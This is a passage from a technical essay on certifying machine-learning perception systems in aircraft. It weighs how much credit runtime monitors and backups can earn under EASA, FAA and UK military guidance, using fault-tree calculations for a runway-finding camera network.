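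A company that used the same monitor to lower the network's assurance level from A to C and to make up for the missing lens flare test would be counting it twice. The case for level C assumed that the company would do all the level C work, so the monitor would now have to compensate for both the less rigorous development and the missing test. A second protection, or a ban on landing towards a low sun, would be easier to defend.

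EASA also gives credit for independent checks on the ground. EASA writes in its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities that AI tools may not need qualification (formal approval for safety-related work) if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". For example, a tool that labels runway images might not need qualification if people check every label. A monitor in flight can rarely check the network's output that thoroughly, so it makes sense to give the monitor only partial credit.

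### The rule for independent members

Engineers assign assurance levels with the industry guideline ARP4754, which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-79.

The guideline uses functional failure sets, each made up of one or more independent members (functions, or items of software or hardware) whose failure leads to a particular failure condition. In fault-tree terms, each set is a minimal cut set (a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event), where the failures are development errors.

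If a set has only one member, that member needs the full level for the failure class. If it has several, the 2010 edition, ARP4754A, gives the company two options:

| Failure class | Option 1: one member at | Option 2: two members at | Lowest level for the other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B | C |
| Hazardous | B | C | D |
| Major | C | D | No fixed minimum |

Each of the other members also needs the level that its own errors would require if nothing else failed. If an error in one member could cause a hazardous failure by itself, that member needs level B even where the table would allow C. Splitting the function into more parts does not avoid the higher levels either, because a catastrophic set always needs at least one member at level A or two at level B.

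Fenn and colleagues write that when this rule is applied with a monitor, the monitor typically gets level A and uses simple technology that engineers can verify, while the complex function gets level C. For a main function with a backup, ARP4754A allows level A for the main function and level C for the backup if they are sufficiently independent. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels when the main function uses machine learning, so that the conventional backup gets level A.

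EASA's Issue 02 refers applicants to the newer edition, ARP4754B/ED-79B, "with adaptation". *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, a page from AFuzion, which sells training in these standards, lists changes to how assurance levels are assigned. SAE International's *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives non-binding advice on parts of the new edition that may need clarification. An applicant should therefore treat the table as the established principle, take the exact conditions from ARP4754B, and agree with EASA on how they apply to a trained model.

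ARP4754A distinguishes two forms of independence. Functions are independent if they have different requirements, so that one wrong requirement is unlikely to affect both. Items are independent if their developers built them differently, so that one coding mistake is unlikely to affect both. If two teams write separate programs from the same specification, the programs are independent items but do not provide independent functions. The programs could get lower assurance levels, but the function that the specification describes would stay at level A.

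### The landing system's fault tree

Suppose that during the automatic landing in fog, a monitor compares the position from the camera with the position from satellite navigation and commands an automatic go-around if they differ by more than a set distance. As in earlier examples, the network makes 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per flight hour. We assume for now that the go-around always works.

The top event is that the autopilot follows guidance thirty metres off to one side without a warning. Its limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Below it is an OR gate, so any one of these branches is enough to cause it:

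- *Missed error.* The network makes a dangerous error AND the working monitor fails to detect it, which has probability m.
- *Dead monitor.* The network makes a dangerous error AND the monitor's hardware has already failed without anyone noticing, which has probability h.
- *Shared cause.* One event defeats both the network and the monitor, such as a fault in a computer that runs both.

The certification rules forbid any single failure that leads to catastrophe, so the monitor needs its own computer and power supply. If the company provides these and finds no other shared cause, the limit becomes

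3.6 × 10⁻⁴ × (m + h) ≤ 10⁻⁹, so m + h ≤ 2.8 × 10⁻⁶.

Suppose the monitor's hardware fails silently once in 100,000 hours. If the monitor tests itself only before take-off, h is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of a four-hour flight. That alone puts the top event at 14 times its limit. A self-test ten minutes before landing reduces h to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ for m, so the monitor may miss at most about one dangerous error in 900,000.

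With the monitor at level A and the network at level C, this design satisfies the rule for functional failure sets, but it probably cannot satisfy the probability limit. Level A gives confidence that the monitor's software compares the two positions correctly. It does not make satellite navigation more accurate, or prevent the network from making an error slightly smaller than the alarm threshold. Assurance levels are not probabilities, so the company cannot multiply them to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

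A conventional fault tree could hide this problem because it includes only hardware failures. If the network's processor produced wrong outputs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the tree would give about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the top event, far below the limit. It would leave out the errors the network makes on working hardware, which are 36 times as frequent as the processor's. EASA asks for performance metrics that conservatively estimate each failure mode, which should prevent this omission.

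The table shows how the demands change with the failure class. It excludes hardware failures and applies only if the network's own effects do not require a higher level.

| Failure class of wrong guidance | Possible levels | Dangerous errors the monitor may miss | Errors it must catch in a row for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Monitor A, network C | 1 in 360,000 | 1.7 million |
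| Hazardous | Monitor B and network D, or both C | 1 in 3,600 | 17,000 |
| Major | Monitor C and network D, or both D | 1 in 36 | 170 |

Credit for a monitor is easiest to justify for major failures, but the company has the least need for it there, because the network would need only level C without a monitor and EASA already accepts that. For catastrophic failures, the credit could turn a rejection into a possible approval, but the monitor would have to be almost perfect. Hazardous failures are probably the most interesting case, because the monitor could lower the network's required level from B to C. Testing the monitor with 17,000 artificial errors would be a large task, but feasible if the company can show that those errors represent real ones.

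### What EASA's documents allow

In Issue 02, EASA wants the company to assign assurance levels "down to the AI/ML constituent level" but not to reduce the level of any item inside the constituent. A monitor can therefore lower the network's level if it is a separate, conventional item outside the constituent, but not if the company draws the boundary to include it. A system with several AI/ML constituents may have a different level for each.

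EASA's exclusion of levels A and B applies to items inside the constituent, not to the failure conditions of the aircraft. The network could not be certified for the automatic landing in fog on its own. But read literally, Issue 02 would permit this use if a level A monitor outside the constituent lowered the network's assurance level to C. Two independent conventional protections at level B would have the same effect under option 2. EASA might still refuse, because it based the exclusion partly on its lack of operational experience, and adding a monitor would not give it that experience.

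EASA accepts unsupervised learning only up to level D. Every component in a set whose combined failure would be catastrophic must be at level C or higher, so a component trained this way could not belong to one. It could belong to a set whose combined failure would be hazardous if the set also included a conventional monitor at level B.

EASA's draft rules, NPA 2025-07, seem to keep the same basic approach. EASA told Halldale that assurance requirements vary with the level of safety impact, "as with classical systems". Until EASA publishes its planned second proposal, companies will probably have to settle how much credit a monitor gets on each project.

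### The draft industry standard

The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to supply the detailed development process for machine learning. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, at level C or below. It excludes information security and human factors.

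The draft of ED-324 leaves architecture largely to existing standards, so engineers would still use ARP4754 to design the system and assign assurance levels. The ED-324 process would start at the boundary of the "machine learning constituent", which can contain several items or form part of one. A company would therefore get credit for a monitor under ARP4754, then follow ED-324 for the network at the resulting level.

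However, according to one sentence in the slides, companies must still perform a functional hazard assessment and cannot use the standard "if the outcome is higher than" level C. A functional hazard assessment classifies failures before anyone has chosen an architecture, so this limit could exclude every function with a hazardous or catastrophic failure. But the slides express the limit as an item's level, which engineers assign after choosing the architecture. Applying the limit to the item would allow a level C network behind a level A monitor, and this reading fits better with EASA's text.

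The draft also seems to leave little room for anything like safety risk mitigation. The slides describe a deployed model as either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. The developer may list known faults in open problem reports, but this allowance is much narrower than EASA's, since EASA is willing to accept partly met objectives if a monitor covers the risk.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. In 2025, EUROCAE planned to publish it at the end of that year. SAE's first ballot brought about 1,800 comments, and the August 2025 slides gave June 2026 as the new target. In late 2026, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases were due in June 2027. An applicant at that time could therefore use the draft to plan its work but could not cite a published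 standard.

### Net safety benefit

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper may add a different kind of credit. According to mefby, EASA proposes a "net safety benefit", under which an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one lower than otherwise required. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a defined minimum, and a dedicated EASA governance board would judge each case.

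These details come from mefby's summary. EASA does not mention net safety benefit in its announcement of the draft. In its September 2026 paper, EASA makes the related point that some AI applications bring a "demonstrable safety benefit" by reducing existing risks or allowing improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. But EASA does not mention lowering the assurance level there, and it insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

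A monitor earns credit because it stops some of the network's errors from causing harm. Net safety benefit would give credit for accidents that the system prevents elsewhere, even if nothing catches its own errors. Suppose that at small airfields without radio landing aids, aircraft miss the runway once in 500,000 landings, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. A camera aid prevents half of these accidents but causes one in ten million landings through wrong guidance. The net benefit per landing is

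10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷ = 9 × 10⁻⁷.

If less rigorous development made wrong guidance five times as common, the aid would still prevent twice as many accidents as it caused. That may benefit passengers as a whole. However, the aid would cause five times as many accidents as before, and nothing in the aircraft would be better at stopping them. With a monitor, by contrast, the company has to show that the failure condition stays within its original limit.

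The proposal could matter most for hazardous failures. A one-level reduction would take a network from level B to level C, the highest EASA accepts under Issue 02. If EASA keeps that limit and applies it after the reduction, net safety benefit would allow currently excluded applications without requiring a monitor.

The main difficulty is proving the benefit. mefby reports that the draft also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather data. If the crew does not see the system's output, such operations would show how often the camera aid is wrong at real airfields, but not how many accidents it prevents, because that depends on how pilots respond to it. Some pilots might accept worse visibility because they have the aid, which would reduce the benefit.

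### Protecting integrity but losing availability

Credit for a monitor depends on the aircraft being safe after an alarm. Fenn and colleagues point out that the usual arrangement of function and monitor implicitly treats loss of function as the lesser concern. For the landing system without a backup, loss of guidance has its own fault tree, with one OR gate and no AND gates:

| Event that removes the guidance | Assumed rate per flight hour |
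|---|---|
| The network or its hardware stops working | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The monitor correctly rejects a dangerous error | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The monitor raises a false alarm | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The design's total of 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ just meets the clear-day limit of 10⁻³. At fifty feet in fog, losing guidance might be classed as hazardous. The limit would then be 10⁻⁷, and the total would exceed it by a factor of 9,600.

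The design also fails to meet the assurance-level requirements. An error in the network can by itself cause the loss of guidance, so the network is the only member of a functional failure set for a hazardous condition and needs level B. The monitor reduced the network's level for wrong guidance to C, but the network has to meet the higher of the two levels, and EASA does not accept level B. A better monitor cannot solve this, because guidance is lost when the monitor works as intended. The company needs a backup that can keep guiding the aircraft, or an operating limit that makes the loss less severe.

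### Unproven independence

The AND gates in the fault tree are valid only if the network and monitor are independent. Engineers check this with a common mode analysis, examining each AND gate for anything that could cause both input failures, such as a shared sensor, tool, requirement or power supply.

The case for a lower assurance level is fairly strong for the comparison with satellite navigation, because glare, snow and wrong labels can mislead the network but do not affect the satellite signals. The case is weaker for the runway geometry check, which would miss an error if the network's four corners were wrong but consistent with each other.

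The rule has no intermediate category for members that are mostly independent. If the company cannot justify an AND gate, the network becomes the only member of the set and needs level A for a catastrophic failure. Good test results alone do not restore the credit, because the tests may not include the shared cause.

Two runway-finding networks that learn from the same images would share any flaws in the data. Separate code would at most make the items independent, while the functions would still depend on the same data. This matters because a company could otherwise pair two networks under option 2 and avoid building a conventional monitor. Option 2 requires only two members at level C for a hazardous failure, and EASA accepts machine learning at that level.

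### A backup that cannot do the job

The fault tree for wrong guidance assumed that the go-around always works. But even an automatic go-around comes too late in about the last 32 feet, which the aircraft in the earlier example covers in roughly three seconds. If the camera guides the last five minutes of the flight and errors are spread evenly over that time, about 1% of them occur in those three seconds. The rate of dangerous errors with no effective backup is then

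3.6 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour,

which is 3,600 times the catastrophic limit, however good the monitor is.

This is somewhat pessimistic, because an aircraft cannot drift thirty metres sideways in three seconds from a stable approach. The company could therefore argue that a late sideways error is harmless, but it would need simulations of the aircraft and autopilot to support this. The argument would not cover height errors, which could still cause a hard landing within that time.

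A radio landing aid could guide the aircraft all the way to the runway, but the company could claim the credit only at airfields that have one. Satellite navigation is available almost everywhere, but may be too imprecise for landing. The company could still claim credit for the monitor's ability to detect wrong guidance, but it would need another way to land the aircraft.

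## Does relying on mitigation weaken learning assurance?

A company that has paid for a good monitor and a backup might ask why it should also spend a year collecting images of snowy runways. If it can skip that work, safety risk mitigation could gradually make learning assurance pointless, even though EASA treats both as parts of one framework.

### The undercutting argument

Set out as an argument, this worry has four steps:

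1. If a protection keeps the risk acceptable whatever the model does, evidence about the model adds nothing to safety.
2. EASA accepts partial coverage of the learning assurance objectives when a protection covers the remaining risk.
3. Adding a protection costs less than completing the evidence, and companies will choose the cheaper route.
4. Learning assurance therefore becomes optional in practice.

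The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, as is its step about cost, but the step about partial coverage comes from EASA's text. The idea that a protection could make the model's behaviour irrelevant is close to one in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024 by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), EASA's American counterpart. The FAA asks why anyone needs the complex function if the backup is good enough, but it doesn't conclude that learning assurance is optional.

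The European Cockpit Association comes closer to arguing that relying on mitigation weakens learning assurance when it warns against accepting less understanding of a system because it is "AI". However, it objects to black boxes in general rather than to mitigation. If a manufacturer or an authority holds that view, comments on EASA's 2025 draft rules would be a natural place to argue for it, and EASA's response to those comments should show whether anyone did.

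### When the network's behaviour stops mattering

For some systems, evidence about the network adds nothing to safety. In the taxi example, the monitor's threshold allows for a network that keeps accelerating the aircraft until the brakes act. If the engines can't accelerate the aircraft harder than the threshold assumes, no command from the network can take it past the stop line while the sensors, monitor and brakes work.

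A landing camera is different because its monitor misses some errors, so the network's error rate still matters. The company could ignore that rate only by assuming that the network is dangerously wrong on every landing. With one landing per four-hour flight, the network would make 0.25 errors per hour. To stay within the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure, the monitor could miss at most one error in 25,000. Showing this with 99% confidence would require the monitor to catch about 115,000 test errors in a row.

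If the company can show that the network makes only 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per hour, about 170 test errors are enough to test the monitor. This evidence about the network reduces the testing work by a factor of roughly 700.

The network's reliability would matter even with a perfect monitor, because backups can fail too. Suppose that in the automatic landing in fog, the monitor catches every error, but an automatic go-around ends in an accident once in a million attempts. The limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ over a four-hour flight, so the system can trigger a go-around on at most one landing in 250. A network that triggers one on every hundredth landing would exceed the limit by a factor of 2.5.

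Fenn and colleagues set similarly strict conditions for runtime assurance at level A. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the machine-learning function in all operating conditions, and no failure of that function may disable the monitor. They think separating the monitor from the function could in principle meet the second condition, but find it unclear whether any monitor can meet the first.

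A company could test the premise for its own design by replacing the network, in a simulator, with software that produces the most harmful output the monitor will accept. If the aircraft stays safe, the company has good grounds for saying that the network's behaviour doesn't matter. The taxi system might well pass. The landing camera with only a runway geometry check would fail if the software selected a parallel runway of the same size.

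### How much EASA concedes

EASA's stated reason for accepting partial coverage is that full coverage could be impractical for some applications, not that a protection exists. EASA also has the company define the activities for all the other building blocks before deciding whether to add mitigation. A company that skipped an easy lens flare test because it had a monitor would be going against that reasoning, although neither SRM objective clearly forbids it.

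The undercutting argument gets more support from EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, which calls for assurance effort to match the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". A monitor reduces reliance on the network, so this principle seems to justify less evidence. But EASA applies it strictly to tools, requiring qualification at a level that matches the risk if someone relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without full and independent verification. By that standard, a monitor that misses one error in 36 leaves the aircraft relying on the network to some extent.

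The rules for assurance levels also require at least level C for the network, even with a level A monitor and backup, if the combined failure would be catastrophic. Fenn and colleagues add that a designer may reduce the level only once, so a reduction for the whole system rules out another for an item within it.

However, the level C minimum is weaker than it looks, because mitigation lets a company meet the objectives only partly, and EASA doesn't say how many it must meet in full. The argument that mitigation undercuts learning assurance is most persuasive here. A company could add a little protection, leave one more objective incomplete, and do the same on its next project, with no rule setting a limit. Learning assurance could gradually shrink as a result.

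A short list of objectives that mitigation is never allowed to cover would largely solve this problem. EASA could check whether the problem is real by publishing, without naming companies, which objectives each approved project left incomplete and what protection covered the gap. If the lists of incomplete objectives grew longer over the years for similar systems, the argument would be right about the trend.

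### Is a protection the cheaper route?

The claim that companies will choose protection over evidence is a guess about their motives, not based on a documented case. It is plausible for the simple aids that will probably come first. An airliner already carries satellite navigation, so comparing the satellite position with the camera's estimate costs little more than some software, while labelling another 100,000 images could cost far more.

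Relying on a monitor is less plausible for harder tasks. Fenn and colleagues note that current practice assumes a monitor costs much less to develop and assure than the function it checks, and they doubt that this holds for machine learning. A monitor that receives only the network's output needs criteria for safe output, which are hard to write without knowing what was in the camera image. Timing is also a problem because the network may run on specialised hardware that is faster than the monitor's computer, so the monitor could compare the network's result for one image with the result expected for another.

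Companies also have a commercial reason to improve the network, since few airlines would buy a landing aid that stops providing guidance in every snow shower. But this pressure mainly rewards guidance that is usually available, so it may protect training more than assurance. It gives companies much less reason to maintain an independent test set, keep careful records of labelling errors, or search for rare mistakes that the monitor would hide from customers anyway.

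Cost figures from a few completed projects would help settle this, especially if they separated the cost of training the network from the cost of producing evidence for the authority.

### The case for putting architecture first

Some engineers might accept most of the undercutting argument and see no problem in it. They would say that a company with a limited budget should spend it on the parts of the system whose safety it can demonstrate.

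They could start with the FAA's concession that nobody can trace a network's weights back to requirements. The FAA also sees a problem for failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. With a learned model, engineers may be unable to identify the abnormal behaviour they need to list.

Learning assurance tries to fill this gap with objectives for data, training and verification. But systems developed under these objectives have almost no service record, so nobody has shown that meeting more of the objectives leads to fewer failures in service. A company could document its dataset perfectly and still have a network that relies on approach lights.

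A simple monitor provides more solid evidence. The stopping-distance check in the taxi example is one line of algebra, and an engineer can prove that it is correct, test the code at its limits, and measure how quickly the brakes respond. None of this depends on how the network works, so the evidence would still hold if the network were completely retrained. A company that relies on learning assurance has to repeat much of its work for each new version of the network.

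This is roughly the reasoning behind Simplex and F3269, and it has gained support over time. In March 2021, Delseny and colleagues, specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, set out seven main challenges for certifying machine learning, including data quality, explainability and robustness. They focused on the learned component, at every level of criticality, and addressed the wider system only under the challenge they called resilience. Guillaume Soudain of EASA, the named author of Issue 02, was one of the reviewers.

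Five years later, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends starting instead with the whole system, including its human operators, before focusing the hazard analysis on the AI component. But it limits this approach to systems that can accept or accommodate the AI's unreliability.

EASA may be moving in the same direction with its latest draft, Proposed Issue 03. According to mefby, EASA accepts in the draft that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty". Learning assurance is still central to the draft, so this is at most a shift in emphasis.

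The architecture-first case is convincing for functions like speed control, where trusted sensors can measure the danger. It is weaker for perception because simple software can be free of faults and still check the wrong thing. The objection that learning assurance has no proven link to failures in service also applies to perception monitors. Companies usually measure a monitor's miss rate on artificial errors and have not shown that it predicts the miss rate in service. Under DO-178C, authorities are also expected to trust a rigorous process without converting it into a failure rate, although conventional software has decades of service behind it.

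An experiment could test the disputed link by giving the same runway-finding task to, say, forty teams and randomly assigning half of them to meet all of EASA's learning assurance objectives for level C. The others would only have to reach the same accuracy on their own test data. The researchers would then run all forty networks on images from airfields that no team had seen. If the networks developed under the full objectives made clearly fewer dangerous errors, the process would be adding a benefit that accuracy figures don't capture. Knight and Leveson needed students to write their 27 programs, but Ron and colleagues have since obtained 48 from AI coding tools, so an experiment of this size may now be affordable.

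### The FAA's position

The FAA hasn't adopted either side's view. It expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned models, which no longer change once in service, because those rules only require that equipment does its job and that failures have acceptable effects. It considers the more detailed guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate. The FAA wants new guidance to cover both how to show that a trained network behaves as intended and how the surrounding system limits the harm when it doesn't, so a company with a monitor would still have to provide evidence about the network.

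In the roadmap, runtime assurance is a research topic and not yet an accepted solution. The FAA thinks it may be possible to extend the method to learned AI, but wants answers to three questions:

- *Did the developer design the evaluation model correctly?* For the landing camera, this means asking whether the monitor's test separates dangerous guidance from safe guidance.
- *Why is the secondary system only a backup if it can guarantee safe performance?* A company should be able to say what the network adds.
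- *How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?* A backup that has worked in fifty simulated landings is weak support for a claim about a million real ones.

If a secondary system can keep the aircraft safe, why use the network? Often the reason is that the network provides the useful function and the backup provides only safety. A go-around is safe but doesn't get the passengers to their destination, and brakes can keep an aircraft behind a stop line but can't taxi it to the gate. The case for the network is weaker when the backup can do the whole job. At an airfield with a radio landing aid that works in every permitted condition, the company may have no safety reason to use the camera. Fenn and colleagues call a similar question legitimate for the collision-avoidance hybrid, where the answer was that networks save memory and power.

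The FAA is also exploring, with NASA and industry, a different way to organise the evidence, called Overarching Properties. An applicant argues that the system has three properties. *Intent* means that the stated behaviour is what people want. *Correctness* means that, in foreseeable conditions, the system behaves as stated. *Innocuity* means that anything in the system beyond the stated behaviour has no unacceptable effect. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, which makes sense because a network may have learned unintended shortcuts.

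This scheme helps show where the disagreement about mitigation lies. A monitor can contribute a lot to innocuity, since it can stop a learned shortcut from affecting the aircraft even if nobody knows the shortcut exists. It contributes little to correctness, because a camera that the monitor rejects on half of all landings still doesn't work as required. It contributes nothing to intent, so an applicant with only a monitor would have a good argument for innocuity alone.

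Later American work has continued both lines of research. The FAA's slides about the roadmap (2024) list means of compliance and runtime assurance together as research on making AI safe. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies Overarching Properties to an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. It tries to argue for safety at level A, which EASA does not yet accept for machine learning, but this is an argument in a research report and far from an approval.

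For real projects, the FAA suggests starting with functions whose failure would be minor, whereas EASA's current limit also allows major ones. In 2024, the FAA thought that authorities and industry might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years. It had also scheduled its first position papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026. Such papers could settle much of the disagreement in practice by stating how much evidence about the network the FAA wants when a monitor is present.

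### What a protection takes from learning assurance

The design of a monitor and its backup usually depends on facts that learning assurance supplies. The table shows what would happen to the landing system's protection without those facts.

| Evidence from learning assurance | How the protection uses it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The network's error rate on independent test images | To set the highest acceptable miss rate and predict how often the backup will act | The company has to assume a very bad network |
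| The ODD | To set the limits that an ODD monitor enforces | The monitor has no justified limits |
| Conditions in which the network does badly | To choose which errors to test the monitor on | The tests may cover only errors that are easy to imagine |
| Recordings from service | To check whether the monitor misses real errors | Missed errors may go unnoticed until an incident |

The error rate matters to the crew as well as to the calculation. Suppose an airline makes 1,000 landings a day with the camera. If the network triggers a go-around on one landing in 100, controllers have to fit ten aircraft a day back into the traffic. At one in 10,000, they have to fit in one every ten days. Fenn and colleagues stress that the choice of backup depends on how often the aircraft needs it. A basic backup may be acceptable if the aircraft rarely needs it, but not if it needs it on every tenth flight.

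The ODD shows both the value and the limits of learning assurance. An ODD monitor can enforce a maximum bank angle only because someone has worked out which bank angles the evidence about the network covers. But Fenn and colleagues note that such a monitor assumes a complete definition of the operating domain, which is hard to achieve for perception. They add that some inputs inside the domain will still be unexpected, and that a monitor for them is hard to specify. If the ODD leaves out wet runways that reflect the sky, the omission weakens both the evidence about the network and the monitor.

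Learning assurance matters most where there is no fallback, such as in the last 32 feet of the landing, because the company then depends on the network rarely making a dangerous error. An engineer who puts architecture first would probably stop using the camera at that height, which is a good solution if the pilot can see the runway.

These uses seem to justify only part of learning assurance. The monitor depends on the ODD, the test results and the recordings, but not on a generalisation bound derived from the training data or an explanation of every odd output. The argument that mitigation undercuts learning assurance therefore fails for the evidence that the protection relies on, but has some force for the rest. A company could identify which evidence the protection relies on by removing one piece at a time from its safety case and checking whether any claim about the monitor or backup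 loses its support.

### The UK military notice

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) contains statements that both sides could quote. The regulator issued the notice in October as guidance for systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features.

Much of the notice favours architectural mitigation. The authority says that AI differs from conventional software mainly in its low-level requirements and their verification. The authority also says it cannot currently prescribe a solution to the resulting problems without architectural mitigation. It urges designers to reduce the criticality of AI components as far as practicable, for example with safety monitors built by traditional methods. For drones that keep adapting in service, it expects an "assurance deficit" that may require safety nets, manual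 overrides, kill switches or limits on operations.

The notice also says that testing an AI component in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". This sentence is about testing, not mitigation, so it doesn't reject the undercutting argument, though supporters of learning assurance could read it that way. The authority goes on to conclude that designers should acknowledge possible abnormal behaviour and mitigate it. It therefore rejects replacing development assurance with testing but leaves open how far a monitor could substitute for missing evidence.

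This differs in tone from the FAA's roadmap, which suggests that extensive stress testing of the AI component, along with tests of the system and the aircraft, may help where existing verification methods fall short. The two positions are compatible if testing adds to the other evidence rather than replacing it.

The two halves of the notice are also consistent, because reducing a component's criticality lowers the level of assurance it needs, but the authority still expects the company to provide assurance at that lower level. It wants clear performance targets for the AI in its operating context, and evidence whose strength matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces an existing method, the authority suggests that the new system may have to perform at least as well overall.

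The most useful reply to the undercutting argument comes from a principle that the notice applies unchanged to AI. Under British safety regulation, risk should be tolerable and also "as low as reasonably practicable", so an organisation must make further improvements unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A monitor that brings the risk within the limit therefore isn't enough if further improvements are reasonably practicable. If a two-week test for lens flare could reveal a fault that the company can fix cheaply, the company should run the test. In SRM-01, EASA instead asks whether the residual risk is acceptable, which gives a company less reason to keep reducing risk once it has met the target.

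The notice is guidance, and its effect will depend on how military projects apply it. To tell which half of it has more influence in practice, one would need to know what evidence about the AI the authority has demanded in projects that already had a good monitor.

### Do two weak lines of evidence add up?

An applicant who uses mitigation will often have incomplete evidence about both the network and the monitor. Whether these two moderately good cases together make one strong case depends on how the safety argument uses them.

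Suppose the company is 90% confident that the network makes no more than 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per hour, and 90% confident that the monitor misses no more than one in 36. The calculation for a major failure needs both figures, which adds doubt because either one could be wrong. The company's confidence that both are correct could be as low as 80%. An unexpectedly good monitor might make up for a worse network, but the company can't count on that.

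Two lines of evidence can reduce doubt when each supports the whole claim on its own. For example, the company might have both the calculation above and a long record of the complete system flying without an undetected error. If each has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and those chances are independent, the probability that both do is 1%.

Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood examined such "multi-legged" arguments in 2003, treating two lines of argument rather like two channels in a redundant system. The comparison carries over the familiar problem of shared causes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the ODD is wrong in a way that defeats both lines, and that each line has enough further doubt of its own to bring its total to 10%. The probability that both fail is then

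0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

which is more than five times the figure for independent doubts. Better evidence on either side would barely change it, since nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the ODD.

In 2007, Littlewood and David Wright studied an idealised safety system with one line of evidence from statistical testing and another from verification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second line cut the doubt to about a third. They also found cases in which adding an entirely favourable second line reduced their confidence.

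Something similar could easily happen with a landing monitor. Suppose the company estimates that the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and the monitor raises no alarm in 10,000 hours of flying. If the estimate is right and the monitor works, the monitor should have caught about ten errors, and the chance of it catching none is about 1 in 22,000. Either the network is much better than the company thought, or the monitor cannot detect the network's errors.

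Suppose the company had initially put the chance that the network makes practically no errors at 5%, and the chance that the monitor is blind at 1%. The probability of having both a blind monitor and a network that makes errors at the estimated rate was then just under 1%. After 10,000 hours without an alarm, Bayes' rule raises it to about 16%. An engineer who knew the expected error rate would therefore inspect the monitor, although a manager might see the same record as proof that the system is safe.

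This example also suggests that evidence about the network is still useful when the protection is good, because without an estimate of the network's error rate, the company could not tell that the silence was suspicious.

To get support from two lines of evidence, a company should therefore work on what they share. It could have a separate team choose the conditions for testing the monitor, without seeing the ODD that the network's developers wrote. If that team's list included wet runways that reflect the sky, the company would find a flaw common to both lines before an aircraft encountered it. Littlewood and Wright left open whether the odd effects in their model arise when real experts judge real systems. Authorities could start to answer this by asking assessors to record their confidence in each line of evidence before a system enters service, and later comparing those figures with the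 errors found.
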